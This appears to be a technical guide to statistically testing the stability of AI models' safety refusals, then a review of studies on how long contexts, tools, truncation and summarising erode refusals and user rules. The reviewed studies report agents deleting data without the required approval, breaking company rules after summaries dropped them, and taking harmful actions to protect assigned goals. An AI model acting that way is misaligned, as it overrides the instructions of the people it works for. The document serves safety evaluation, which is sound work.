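McNemar's test checks whether the flips favour one direction. If the new setting leaves the probability of refusal unchanged, each flip is equally likely to go either way, so b and c should be about equal. The statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), which is 25/75 = 0.33 in the example and gives a p-value of about 0.56. The exact version gives about 0.64. Under both versions, a split of 40 to 35 is consistent with no change in the probability of refusal. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that the exact test is valid with a single run per condition, as long as the items are independent.

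The total number of flips does not measure how evenly they split between the two directions. If, among 1,000 decisions, 100 refusals became compliances and all 100 of the original compliances became refusals, the flip rate would be 20% but the p-value would be 1.

A high p-value also doesn't establish that the refusal rate stayed the same, because a small study can produce a high p-value even when the rate has changed. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a change as large as a chosen margin, say 3 percentage points, in either direction. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), passes if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely inside the margin. For paired data, the standard error is √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n, or 0.87 points in the example. The interval runs from −1.9 to +0.9 points, so the test passes. The choice of margin is a judgement about risk.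 If the model complies with 10% of harmful requests at baseline, a rise of 3 points would mean 30% more compliance.

Cohen's h measures the size of the change on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, and h is about 0.016. By a convention from behavioural research, values below 0.2 are trivial, but that threshold is too high for refusals. A fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 83% gives an h of about 0.2, and it means the model complies with 17% of harmful requests instead of 10%.

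All three methods concern the refusal rate, so none of them can show that individual decisions are stable. Totals of 900 and 895 refusals could result from as few as 5 flips or as many as 205. The refusal rate is the right measure if the requests are interchangeable samples of harmful traffic and the only concern is how often the model complies, but not if the 40 new compliances involve weapons and the 35 new refusals involve song lyrics, or if someone relies on a record that the model refused a particular request.

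Rane applies the logic of equivalence testing to the excess flip rate. A configuration passes if the upper confidence bound on that rate is no more than 0.5 points and fails if the lower bound is above 0.5 points. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. In the 1,000-request example, the new setting passed every test of the refusal rate but fails this one, because the lower bound on its excess flip rate is about 4 points.

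### A published equivalence screen

Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, combines several of these methods into a screen for speculative decoding, a technique in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the main model checks them. The screen compares outputs with and without the technique on each task, using three criteria:

- Cohen's h must be below 0.1.
- An equivalence test must pass at 3 points.
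- A byte-by-byte comparison of the outputs earns a "strong" flag if at least 99.5% are identical, and a "moderate" flag if fewer are identical but the other two criteria hold.

The byte comparison affects only the flag, so a system can pass even if most of its text changed. The 1,000-request example would pass with a moderate flag. The extreme case with 100 flips in each direction would too, because the accompanying script uses only the total number of safe responses in each condition. Kadadekar counted flips separately and found 10 on safety tasks among 2,859 comparisons in one phase, but the criteria don't include this count.

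Kadadekar admits that the cutoff of 0.1 is circular. It is about four times the largest h among 17 comparisons of refusal rates (0.024), and the same comparisons then served as evidence that speculative decoding makes no difference. As a check, Kadadekar recalculated the cutoff from ten of the comparisons, got 0.097, and found that the other seven were below it. This check adds very little, because 16 of the 17 comparisons had an h of exactly zero and the only exception was among the ten. If it had been among the seven, the recalculated cutoff would have been zero and the exception would have exceeded it. Kadadekar suggests a cutoff of 0.2 until independent data exist, which would make the conclusion depend mostly on the equivalence test.

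The equivalence results need rechecking as well. In a comparison of two 16-bit number formats, one model's score on jailbreak prompts moved from 40.8% to 43.5%, and Kadadekar lists this as passing the equivalence test with a 3-point margin. With an observed difference of 2.7 points, the confidence interval fits inside that margin only if the standard error is below about 0.18 points. Even if every flip went in the same direction, that would take roughly 7,900 paired items, and the entire run for that model had 4,006 across all tasks. Kadadekar also estimates that the smallest difference a single comparison could detect is 7.4 to 8.3 points, which casts further doubt on a pass at 3 points.

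### How many items a test needs

A study's power is the probability that it will find an effect of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that the study would probably find, usually with 80% power at a 5% significance level. For a paired comparison, it is about 2.8 × √(flip rate / n). With 1,000 requests and a flip rate of 7.5%, it is 2.4 points. Detecting a true fall of half a point would take about 23,500 requests, so the p-value of 0.56 in the example is almost no evidence about whether a change that small is real.

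Using different requests in the two configurations would raise the minimum detectable effect from 2.4 to about 3.8 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains why pairing helps. Comparing answers to the same question removes much of the noise that comes from which questions the evaluation contains. The noise from variation in the model's own answers remains, but repeated runs can reduce it.

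If flips are rare, a small test may not show any. If the true flip rate is f, the chance of seeing at least one flip in n independent items is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At a flip rate of 0.16%, a test needs about 1,870 items to have a 95% chance of showing at least one flip. A test with 300 items would show none more often than not.

If a test of n items shows no flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper bound at 95% confidence. Zero flips in 300 items is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%, or about 10,000 changed decisions per million requests. Rane's zero flips in 3,380 items lower the bound to 0.09%. Other conventions, such as the two-sided Wilson interval for proportions, give somewhat higher bounds. Using the Wilson interval, *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) calculates an upper bound of 11.35% after 30 repeats without a change,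 and finds that it takes 157 such repeats to get below 2.4%.

These calculations assume independent items, but test sets often contain several versions of one request. Suppose the 1,000 requests are 200 templates with five variants each, and the changes within a template have a correlation of 0.75. The variance is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.75 = 4 times as large, so the test is as precise as one with 250 independent requests. The confidence interval doubles in width, running from −3.3 to +2.3 points, and the equivalence test that passed before now fails.

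A *cluster bootstrap* accounts for related items without a formula. The tester repeatedly draws whole groups of related items at random, with replacement, recalculates the measure each time, and uses the spread of the results as the interval. Rane treated each of 57 academic subjects in one benchmark as a group, which reduced 3,380 items to 2,297 groups. Repeated runs of one request also belong in the same group, because running 100 requests ten times does not produce 1,000 independent items.

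A sweep also makes many comparisons. The 40-cell factorial design has 39 cells to compare with the baseline, and at a 5% significance level about two would appear significant even if no setting had any effect. Holm's method limits the chance of one or more false alarms to 5%. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/39, the next with 0.05/38, and so on, and stops at the first that isn't below its threshold. That comparison and all later ones count as not significant.

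Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real changes harder to detect, so finding no significant differences after correction is weaker evidence of stability than finding none without it. An operator who wants to show that a setting is harmless therefore needs an equivalence test with enough items. Making fewer comparisons also helps. Rane chose the main measures and decision rules before the main runs and labelled everything else exploratory.

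### Errors in scoring

All these measures depend on the labels, and a scoring error can look like a flip. If a scorer mislabels 1% of responses at random, about 2% of requests will appear to flip even if no decision changes, because each request has two labels and either can be wrong.

In Kadadekar's batching study, most of the apparent flips were errors of this sort. Automated scoring found changed labels on 0.51% of safety items, but one reviewer read 63 candidate flips and judged only 17 genuine. Most of the others were artifacts, such as a refusal that the model had reworded. The review lowered the estimated flip rate to about 0.16%. This estimate is uncertain because there was no second reviewer to show how often two people would agree. The review also covered only changed labels, so it couldn't find genuine flips that the scorer had missed.

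Many studies use a language model as the scorer, or judge, and the judge has its own inference settings. In *The Instability of Safety*, the judge ran at its provider's default temperature of 1.0. Qwen 2.5 7B gave byte-identical responses to 154 requests in all five runs at temperature 0, but the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of them, so those differences came from the judge alone.

Setting the judge's temperature to 0 makes its verdicts flip less often but doesn't eliminate the flips. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), doing so lowered the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) fixed the judge's model and settings, ran it ten times on identical inputs at temperature 0, and still measured a 6.4% flip rate. The comparison had the same overall winner every time, so a stable ranking is little evidence that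 the individual verdicts are stable. Both studies tested judges that evaluate answers, so flip rates may differ for judges that classify refusals.

The tester should keep the judge's model version, prompt, temperature, reasoning effort and output limit the same for every cell. Scoring each distinct response once and reusing the label wherever the same text recurs takes little effort and prevents false flips between identical responses. For reworded responses, a majority vote over several judge runs helps. If the judge is a hosted model, the provider may update it partway through a study. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) therefore collected new baseline reruns when it extended its experiments, and it reports how far each judge's flips exceed that judge's own rerun variation.

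The choice of labels also affects the result. Larsen used three labels (refuse, partly comply and comply) and found that 24.9% of requests changed label at least once across 20 combinations of temperature and seed. Merging partial answers with compliance lowered the figure to 17.8%, and merging them with refusal lowered it to 11.4%. A tester could therefore halve the apparent instability by choosing the labels after seeing the results, so the test plan should specify them in advance.

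People should then audit the labels without knowing which configuration produced which response. In the 1,000-request example, two reviewers could read all 75 pairs with changed labels and a random 100 of the other 925. If they found two missed flips among the 100, that would suggest roughly 18 among all 925, which is a substantial number compared with 75. The results should include how well the reviewers agreed with each other. Xu and colleagues reported agreement for their classifier using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two human annotators reached 0.89 with each other, and the classifier reached 0.86 against the labels they settled on.

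### Measures for whole agent runs

An agent can take a harmful step and refuse afterwards, so a single label for its final message can mislead. Suppose the 1,000 requests are tasks for an agent with tools. At baseline, all 900 refusals come before the agent's first tool call. Under the new setting, 300 of the 895 refusals come after it. The refusal rate still falls by only half a percentage point, which doesn't reflect the change in when the agent refuses.

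*When Refusals Fail* (2025) separates immediate refusals from delayed ones for this reason. An agent that refuses late may already have gathered private information or sent data somewhere. Not every early step is harmful, however, so the tester also needs to know which steps the agent carried out. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) labels the steps of each task in advance and calculates a Harm Progression Score:

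HPS = harmful steps executed / harmful steps in the task

An agent that completes one of four harmful steps and then refuses scores 0.25. All harmful steps count equally, so reading a password file adds as much to the score as publishing it. It is also useful to record whether the agent took any harmful step. This yes-or-no result can be analyzed with the same flip measures and tests as a refusal.

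An agent can fail to act without refusing. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a refusal only when the model explicitly declines because the request is harmful or disallowed, and it reports statements of inability separately. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) distinguishes justified refusals from unnecessary ones, and its judge can label a run ambiguous when the evidence doesn't show whether the agent did something unsafe. For the invoice assistant, these labels would distinguish an agent that declined to delete the folder without confirmation from one that never found it.

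*SafeArena* (2025), a benchmark for agents that use websites, measures whether they complete harmful and harmless tasks, and has a judge check the record of each run for refusals. The refusals helped explain why one agent completed fewer harmful tasks than others.

Some studies, such as *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), also calculate harm over only the runs in which the agent did not refuse. This shows how bad the failures are, but it can mislead when comparing configurations because the set of runs changes. Suppose an agent proceeds in 100 of 1,000 runs at baseline, with an average harm score of 0.5, and in 50 of 1,000 runs under a new setting, with an average of 0.8. Harm per non-refused run has risen by 60%, but total harm has fallen from 50 to 40. Studies that report harm per non-refused run should therefore also report the average over all runs.

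Individual steps are also hard to compare across runs because an early flip changes the text the agent sees at every later step. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that variation at a late stage of their medical agent includes the variation accumulated since the start of the run. To measure how a setting affects one decision, a tester can record a run up to that point, replay the same history under each configuration and compare only the next action. Complete runs are still needed to measure how often the agent reaches that decision and what happens afterwards.

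## How the amount of text in context changes agents' decisions

A longer context makes some agents refuse harmful requests more often and others less often. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya and colleagues observed both effects when they added text to tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks agents to do harmful jobs with simulated tools. They used the easiest version of 44 tasks, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that failures would come from the added text rather than task difficulty.

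The padding ranged from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens and was placed before or after the task description. There were four types: random tokens, fiction, factual text related to the type of harm, and other AgentHarm tasks with an instruction to ignore them. An AI judge labelled refusals, and a rubric gave each run a harm score from 0 to 1 for how much of the harmful task the agent completed. The main results are for random tokens placed after the task.

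| Model | Listed window | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grows | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1M | rise from about 5% to nearly 40% at 200K | falls from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2M | fall from about 80% to 10% or 40% at 200K | falls to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128K | dip slightly, then jump near the window's limit | falls by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400K | stay very high up to 150K | stable to 10K, untested beyond |

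The table gives two figures for Grok 4 Fast because the paper does. In the abstract, its refusal rate is about 10% with 200,000 tokens of padding, but the results section describes the rate as half its starting level, which would be about 40%. The rate falls in both versions, and a fall by half is the more cautious figure to rely on.

The DeepSeek-V3.1 result has a similar problem. Hadeliya and colleagues list the model's context window as 128,000 tokens and say they stopped padding at each model's maximum, yet they report its performance at 200,000. They drew the random tokens from a different model's vocabulary and recounted them for DeepSeek, but they don't explain how the longest prompt fit. The provider may have allowed a larger window, or the label may be wrong. If software cut the prompt instead, the result is for a shorter input than the one reported.

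The type and position of the padding also affected the results. GPT-4.1-nano completed more of the harmful work when the padding was fiction than with any other type. Related factual text came next, then random tokens, then other tasks. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost performance more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after.

### Less harm without more refusal

At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's harm score fell to about a third of its original level, and refusals explain only part of the drop. Its refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, which alone would cut the harm score by 37%. Its performance on harmless tasks also halved. If its performance on the harmful tasks it did not refuse halved too, the total cut would be 68%, close to the measured fall. This estimate is rough because a refused run can earn partial credit, but lost ability seems to have mattered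 at least as much as refusal.

Grok 4 Fast is more worrying. With longer contexts it refused less often, but its harm score still fell because it could no longer complete even harmless tasks. A tester who looked only at harm scores would conclude that long contexts made it safer. But a later version that could still complete tasks at 200,000 tokens and refused as rarely would do more harm than the current one.

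A low rate of harm can be similarly ambiguous even without padding. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) measures how often models resolve a conflict by doing harm. The rate was 45.3% when the prompt stated both the facts and the harmful action, 25.4% when the model had to work out the action, and 2.8% when it also had to find the facts in a mailbox. It is impossible to tell from the 2.8% rate alone whether the agents declined to do harm or never resolved the conflict.

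Hadeliya and colleagues also counted delayed refusals, which came after at least one tool call and may have come too late to prevent harm. These were a small share of all refusals, but the share grew with context length, especially for Grok 4 Fast. The researchers suggest that with long contexts, a model may not detect harm until partway through the task.

The growing share of delayed refusals is weak evidence for this explanation when total refusals are falling. If total refusals dropped from 80 to 40 per 100 tasks and delayed refusals stayed at 5, the delayed share would double. The number of delayed refusals per 100 tasks is more informative.

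### Text related to the request

Padding is usually unrelated to the request, but the documents in a real context are often about the same subject. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 chat models on 1,543 risky instructions, each paired with related web text that averaged 5,424 words. Every model had a lower safety rate with the text than with the instruction alone. The rate fell from 74.2% to 13.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 73.7% to 40.4% for GPT-4o, and from 89.9% to 77.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

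These drops are partly due to scoring. With the long text, a case counted as safe only if the model answered safely both when the instruction came first and when it came last. When the instruction appeared alone, one safe answer was enough. If the text had no effect and the two answers were independent, Claude 3.5 Haiku would score 0.899², or 81%, so the stricter rule could explain most of its drop. The same calculation gives 55% for Llama-3.1-8B, far above the 13.4% it scored, so most of its drop must have another cause.

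Two smaller experiments in the same study test the effects of content and length separately. In one, Lu and colleagues paired 400 instructions with random words, unrelated documents or the original related documents, all of the same length. All four models were least safe with the related documents, though the differences were small for the two Llama models. In the other, they varied the length of the text from zero to more than 8,000 words, keeping the most relevant paragraphs in the shorter versions. Safety declined steadily in the Llama models, while in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini it fell sharply over the first 500 words and then barely changed. The GPT models therefore seem to have responded mainly to the text's content, and the Llama models more to its length.

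### Harm that the model has to infer

In *LongSafety*, the instruction is itself risky, and related documents accompany it. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues instead put the harmful request in the context and used a neutral final question to ask for a synthesis. They presented each of 100 harmful requests in four ways. In the control condition, the whole request appeared as one passage. In the other three, the context contained only incomplete parts, and the model had to combine them, follow a chain of references between them, or infer a missing link. The parts appeared either alone (the "0k" condition) or at random points in 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from books.

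The outcome was a *safety ratio*, the share of responses that did not fully carry out the harmful request. Averaged over 15 models, it changed as follows:

| | 0k | 16k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request stated in full | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Request to be inferred | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Having to infer the request lowered the ratio more than the length of the text did. Inference lowered it by 45 points without any filler, and adding filler lowered it by another 13 points, nearly all of them by 16,000 tokens.

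The models behind these averages differed widely. Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 100% to 55%, accounts for more than half of the total decline in the "stated in full" row. When models had to infer the request, GPT-oss-120b fell from 91% to 40% between 0k and 64k, while Qwen3-next-80b-thinking rose from 44% to 60%. As in *When Refusals Fail*, you can't predict even the direction of the change in one model from a result for another.

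In a harmless version of the task, GPT-oss-20b correctly inferred between 95% and 100% of requests from their parts at every context length. Its safety ratio on the hardest harmful requests, however, fell from 86% to 40% as the context grew. The model could still do the task in a long context, so the ratio fell because it withheld fewer harmful answers.

The same control makes the apparent stability in the first row less convincing. When a harmless request appeared in full, GPT-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 95% at 0k to 75% at 64k. The safety ratio counts any unfulfilled request as safe, so the model's 99% on harmful requests at 64k may include some that it failed to answer rather than refused.

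Longer contexts reduced GPT-oss-120b's safety ratio on inferred requests less when reasoning effort was high. At low effort, the ratio fell from 72% at 0k to 12% at 64k. At high effort, it fell from 92% to 63%. Higher effort therefore raised the ratio by 20 points at 0k and by 51 points at 64k, so a test using only short contexts would have understated the gain in long ones.

### Ordinary histories and newer agents

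*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on newer agents. It lengthens the context with ordinary conversation instead of padding. In one of its 103 scenarios, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email. After some unrelated exchanges, the user asks the agent to resume. The approval rule still applies and is still in the conversation history, so if the agent deletes email without approval, truncation is not the cause.

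The experiment crosses a short or long history with whether the user restates the rule when the task resumes. GPT-5.5 completed the task in violation of the rule at these rates:

| | Rule restated | Rule only in the history |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long history | 1.0% | 12.4% |

Varying one factor at a time from the top-left cell would have shown no effect from either change. GPT-5.5 completed about 90% of tasks in all four cells, counting safe and unsafe completions together, so the cause is not a general loss of ability. In the bottom-right cell, four other large models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, had rates of 8.9% to 9.7%, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B reached 31.1%.

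Shen and colleagues also calculate that if the probability of a violation is at least 1% at every opportunity, the probability of at least one violation passes 63% after 100 opportunities. However, the 12.4% can't be used as the minimum risk in such a calculation because it is an average over scenarios. GPT-5.5 might violate the rule almost every time in a few scenarios and almost never in the rest.

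*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models in scripted software-debugging sessions of 5 to 25 turns. Early in each session, the model received a policy with three requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. Mistral Large 3 followed the bullet-point rule in 73% of sessions at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but included the incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules throughout.

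Gamage concludes that compliance with prohibitions decays while compliance with requirements persists, but the detailed results support a narrower claim because most of the decline is in compliance with the ban on bullet points. Mistral also increasingly broke the rule against code blocks, but it obeyed the other three prohibitions at least 87% of the time at every depth. Qwen 3.5 often failed one of the requirements, a closing tag, from the start. All the rules concern formatting, so the results don't show how quickly an agent would stop obeying a ban on disclosing passwords.

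In a second condition, Gamage added about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools, which generally led to more violations. Gamage also tested two of the models with neutral descriptions that were at least as long, and on that basis attributes 62% of the added effect in one model and all of it in the other to the descriptions' subject matter rather than their length.

Tools can also weaken refusals of plainly harmful requests. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, harmful requests about images. With tools such as zooming and text recognition, every model refused less often, by 5.7 points on average. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures to refuse became more common as the number of tool calls rose. But the models chose how many calls to make,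 so this pattern might reflect the kinds of requests that lead to more calls.

Length may not explain all of the difference. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* reports that much of the change in refusal appears as soon as a tool is available, before any instruction to use it. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, placing 94 conflicts in a fuller context shifted the decision margins toward refusal by a roughly constant amount. But when models had to answer with a tool call instead of free text, the rate of harmful actions rose from 47.8% to 73.8%.

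An agent may be right to change its decision when given a realistic history, because earlier messages can contain facts that affect the risk. *DailySafe* (2026) tests this by changing a fact in one earlier message, such as whether a vehicle is short enough to fit in a garage. When the edit removed the danger, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly switched from intervening to going ahead in 70% to 83% of matched cases.

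Later steps may also be harder. *ProgramDistill* (2026) found that coding agents did worse on tasks with more dependent repairs, even among runs with similar prompt lengths. A model may also copy its own earlier mistakes, and Gamage acknowledges that this could have inflated the number of violations late in a session. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a suitable control for this, replacing the model's earlier replies with neutral text of the same length.

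### Competing explanations

Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that padding does more damage when it comes after the task because the model must connect its actions to an instruction far back in the text. Their comparison of positions is consistent with this explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because padding placed after the task is also the last thing the model reads before it acts.

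Experiments that restate the instruction give better evidence. In Shen and colleagues' tests with long histories, restating it reduced GPT-5.5's violations from 12.4% to 1.0% without shortening the context. When Takehi and colleagues repeated the original request and image just before the final answer, failures to refuse fell by 7.6% on average, even though the context became longer. The amount of text therefore can't be the whole cause. But restating a rule also signals that it still applies, so these results don't show whether agents break old rules because the rules are far back in the context or because it's unclear whether they are still in force.

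Distance, too, is only part of the cause. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested mathematics, coding and question answering. With about 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with short input. Performance also fell when the filler was only blank space, and when the relevant information came immediately before the question. These experiments measured the abilities of older models, and nobody has shown that refusals respond the same way.

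Loss of ability is the easiest explanation to check, because harmless tasks measure it directly. It explains much of the change in GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, but it can't explain the change in GPT-oss-20b, which still solved the harmless versions, or in GPT-5.5, which completed as many tasks as before but broke the rule more often. For those two models, the added text changed the safety decision itself.

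Hadeliya and colleagues also suggest that models handle long inputs badly because developers train them mostly on short ones. These experiments can't test that idea because they vary the input, not the training. A direct test would compare versions of one open model whose safety training differed only in the length of the examples.

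## How truncation and summarising remove an agent's instructions

In the long conversations described above, GPT-5.5 sometimes broke a rule that was still in its context. An agent can also break a rule because the harness removed it before the model ran. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) traces trusted rules through context assembly and checks whether they reach the model intact.

### How much history fits

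Before each call to the model, the harness sets aside space for the text it must always send: the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the latest request. It also reserves space for the model's output. The remainder is available for the session's history, such as earlier messages, file contents and tool results. Santos-Grueiro calls this remainder the effective budget:

effective budget = window − fixed overhead − reserved output

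If the history doesn't fit in the model's context window, the harness has to shorten it. It can use truncation, which usually cuts the oldest text, or *compaction*, in which a model writes a summary that replaces the older text.

Suppose a user starts a session with the invoice assistant by saying "Confirm with me before deleting anything", and the history then grows to 18,000 tokens. The fixed overhead is 6,000 tokens, the harness reserves 4,000 for output, and it drops the oldest messages when space runs out.

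| Window | Effective budget | What happens to the 18,000 tokens of history |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 22,000 | all of it fits |
| 28,000 | 18,000 | all of it just fits |
| 24,000 | 14,000 | the oldest 4,000 tokens go, including the rule |

The smallest window is 25% smaller than the largest, but its effective budget is 36% smaller, because the overhead and the output reserve stay the same size. The rule takes up only a few tokens, but the harness drops it first because it is in the oldest message. The model then receives a request to clear out invoices and a tool for deleting them, but no instruction to ask first.

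The effect has a threshold. In this session, every window of 28,000 tokens or more gives the model the same input, and every smaller window removes the rule. A sweep over windows of 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens would therefore find no effect. A sweep over histories of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens with a 32,000-token window would also find none, because the threshold for that window is a history of 22,000 tokens. Testers can use the formula to calculate the threshold and decide which levels to add.

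Santos-Grueiro measured a similar step in seven simulated workflows, including customer refunds and the maintenance of a code repository. Truncation removed the rule in all seven at budgets of 96 and 160 tokens, in six at 320, and in none at 512 or the five larger budgets, up to 16,384. A sweep that started at 512 would have missed the effect. These budgets are tiny by current standards, so the result shows that the change is abrupt but doesn't establish where the threshold lies in a real product.

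Compaction makes it harder to interpret tests that vary how full the context window is. It replaces the history with a short summary, and if that summary omits a rule, the agent can have a nearly empty window but no longer have the rule. A chart of decisions against context fill would group this session with new ones that still have the rule.

### Default windows and overflow in current software

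On a user's own machine, the default window may be smaller than an agent needs. Ollama's page on context length ties the default to the graphics card's memory, as described earlier, but its FAQ gives a single value of 4,096 tokens. A window of that size would be smaller than the fixed overhead in the invoice example, leaving no room for history. Ollama sets the window to the maximum by default for cloud models, so moving a model from the cloud to a laptop can shrink its window without anyone choosing a new value. The command `ollama ps` shows the actual window of a running model.

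The user may also get no warning when the text overflows. According to FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, a page from a course on Ollama, Ollama drops the oldest messages without an error, keeps system messages where it can, and records the cut only in its debug log. This is a secondary account, and the behaviour may change between versions, so a tester should confirm it with the truncation checks described earlier.

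Agent products mostly use compaction, which replaces earlier history with a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cursor and OpenCode among the products that do this, and puts the usual trigger at 90% to 95% of the context window. The agent framework in *SemaClaw* (2026) starts summarising at 75% of the configured context length. With a 200,000-token window, it would already have summarised a session that had reached 160,000 tokens, while a harness with a 90% trigger would still send the whole history. *SemaClaw* also notes that the compressed history no longer contains the rule reminders that the framework adds at the start of a session.

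### Lost, weakened and misdirected rules

A rule can fail to reach the model intact in three ways, which Santos-Grueiro calls eviction, semantic weakening and misbinding. Eviction removes the rule. Semantic weakening leaves a version that permits more, as when "delete artifacts only if verification Z succeeds" becomes "cleanup artifacts when appropriate". Misbinding keeps the words but attaches them to the wrong object. If a user writes "don't delete this folder" and a summary omits the message that named the folder, the rule may protect a different folder. Santos-Grueiro found the least evidence for misbinding.

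Santos-Grueiro measured these failures in 25 test cases, built from five simulated agent setups at different levels of *pressure*, the ratio of the history's length to the space available for it. No rule failed in the five cases below overflow. Hard truncation and rolling summaries each failed in 7 of the 10 cases with moderate overflow and in all 10 with severe overflow. The setups' own configured methods failed in 3 of the moderate cases and 4 of the severe ones. The cases are few and constructed, so they can't be used to estimate how often deployed agents lose rules.

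A larger test used recorded histories from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands. Santos-Grueiro placed a rule either in protected system text or in an early message, then calculated how often the rule would remain as pressure rose.

| Method | Where the rule was | Pressure 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, token limit | system text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, token limit | early message | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
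| AutoGen, keeps the start and end | early message | 43% | 26% | 15% | 0% |
| OpenHands, rolling window | system text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenHands, rolling window | early message | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, summary | early message | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Whether the agent kept every rule or lost every rule depended on where the rules were placed, so Santos-Grueiro proposes reserving space for trusted rules and stopping the agent if they don't fit. The OpenHands rows show the step clearly, and the AutoGen rows show that some methods lose rules well before overflow. The original recordings never came close to overflowing, with a highest pressure of 0.113, so the test shows what would happen in fuller sessions but not how common they are.

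Compaction can lose most of a user's rules even when it preserves the task. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" into long histories and found that only 17% survived compaction on average. In one set of agent sessions, the survival rate reached about 90% for histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as they grew to 100,000. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of the instructions, depending on the test condition. Marking an instruction as important usually helped but never made it survive reliably.

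Newer agents also lose rules when their context is summarised. Salle and colleagues gave coding agents a task with three rules against cheating, one of which banned internet access. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. The researchers also varied the context length that triggers a summary, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The GPT models went through between 15 and 28 summaries per run at the lowest setting and two or fewer at the highest. Task scores barely changed for the two models with million-token context windows.

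Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files, whereas its rules exist only in the context. A control that measures capability may therefore fail to detect that the rules have disappeared. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

### What agents do without the rule

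Santos-Grueiro also tested whether a missing rule leads to unsafe actions. In 90 runs across five hosted models, the final request was neutral and a tool that could break the rule was available. No model proposed an unsafe action. The models completed the task safely in 60 runs, produced malformed output in 21 and refused unnecessarily in 9. The loss of a rule is therefore not enough to show that an agent will act unsafely.

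The result also doesn't show that losing a rule is harmless. The rule was missing or damaged in only 20 of the 90 runs, and zero unsafe actions in 20 independent runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The tool descriptions hinted at the policy in every run, so the models could still infer part of the rule.

Chen's *Governance Decay* (2026) found a large effect under different conditions. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and ended with a request that an agent would naturally complete by breaking that rule. Seven models never broke the rules while the full history was present. After compaction, they broke them in 30% of sessions, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When Chen left the rule out from the beginning, the models took the forbidden action in 47% of sessions.

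A smaller experiment tested whether the missing rule caused the violations. Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, and it took the forbidden action 60% of the time. When Chen restored the rule to the same summary, the rate fell to 0%. The rate was also 0% with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, so a longer context alone did not cause them.

Chen's results probably differ from the 0 in 90 because Chen's final request was for the forbidden action, while Santos-Grueiro's could be completed safely. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not disclosing personal data, which models often follow without being told. A missing rule seems to matter most when nothing else in the request, the tools or the model's training discourages the violation.

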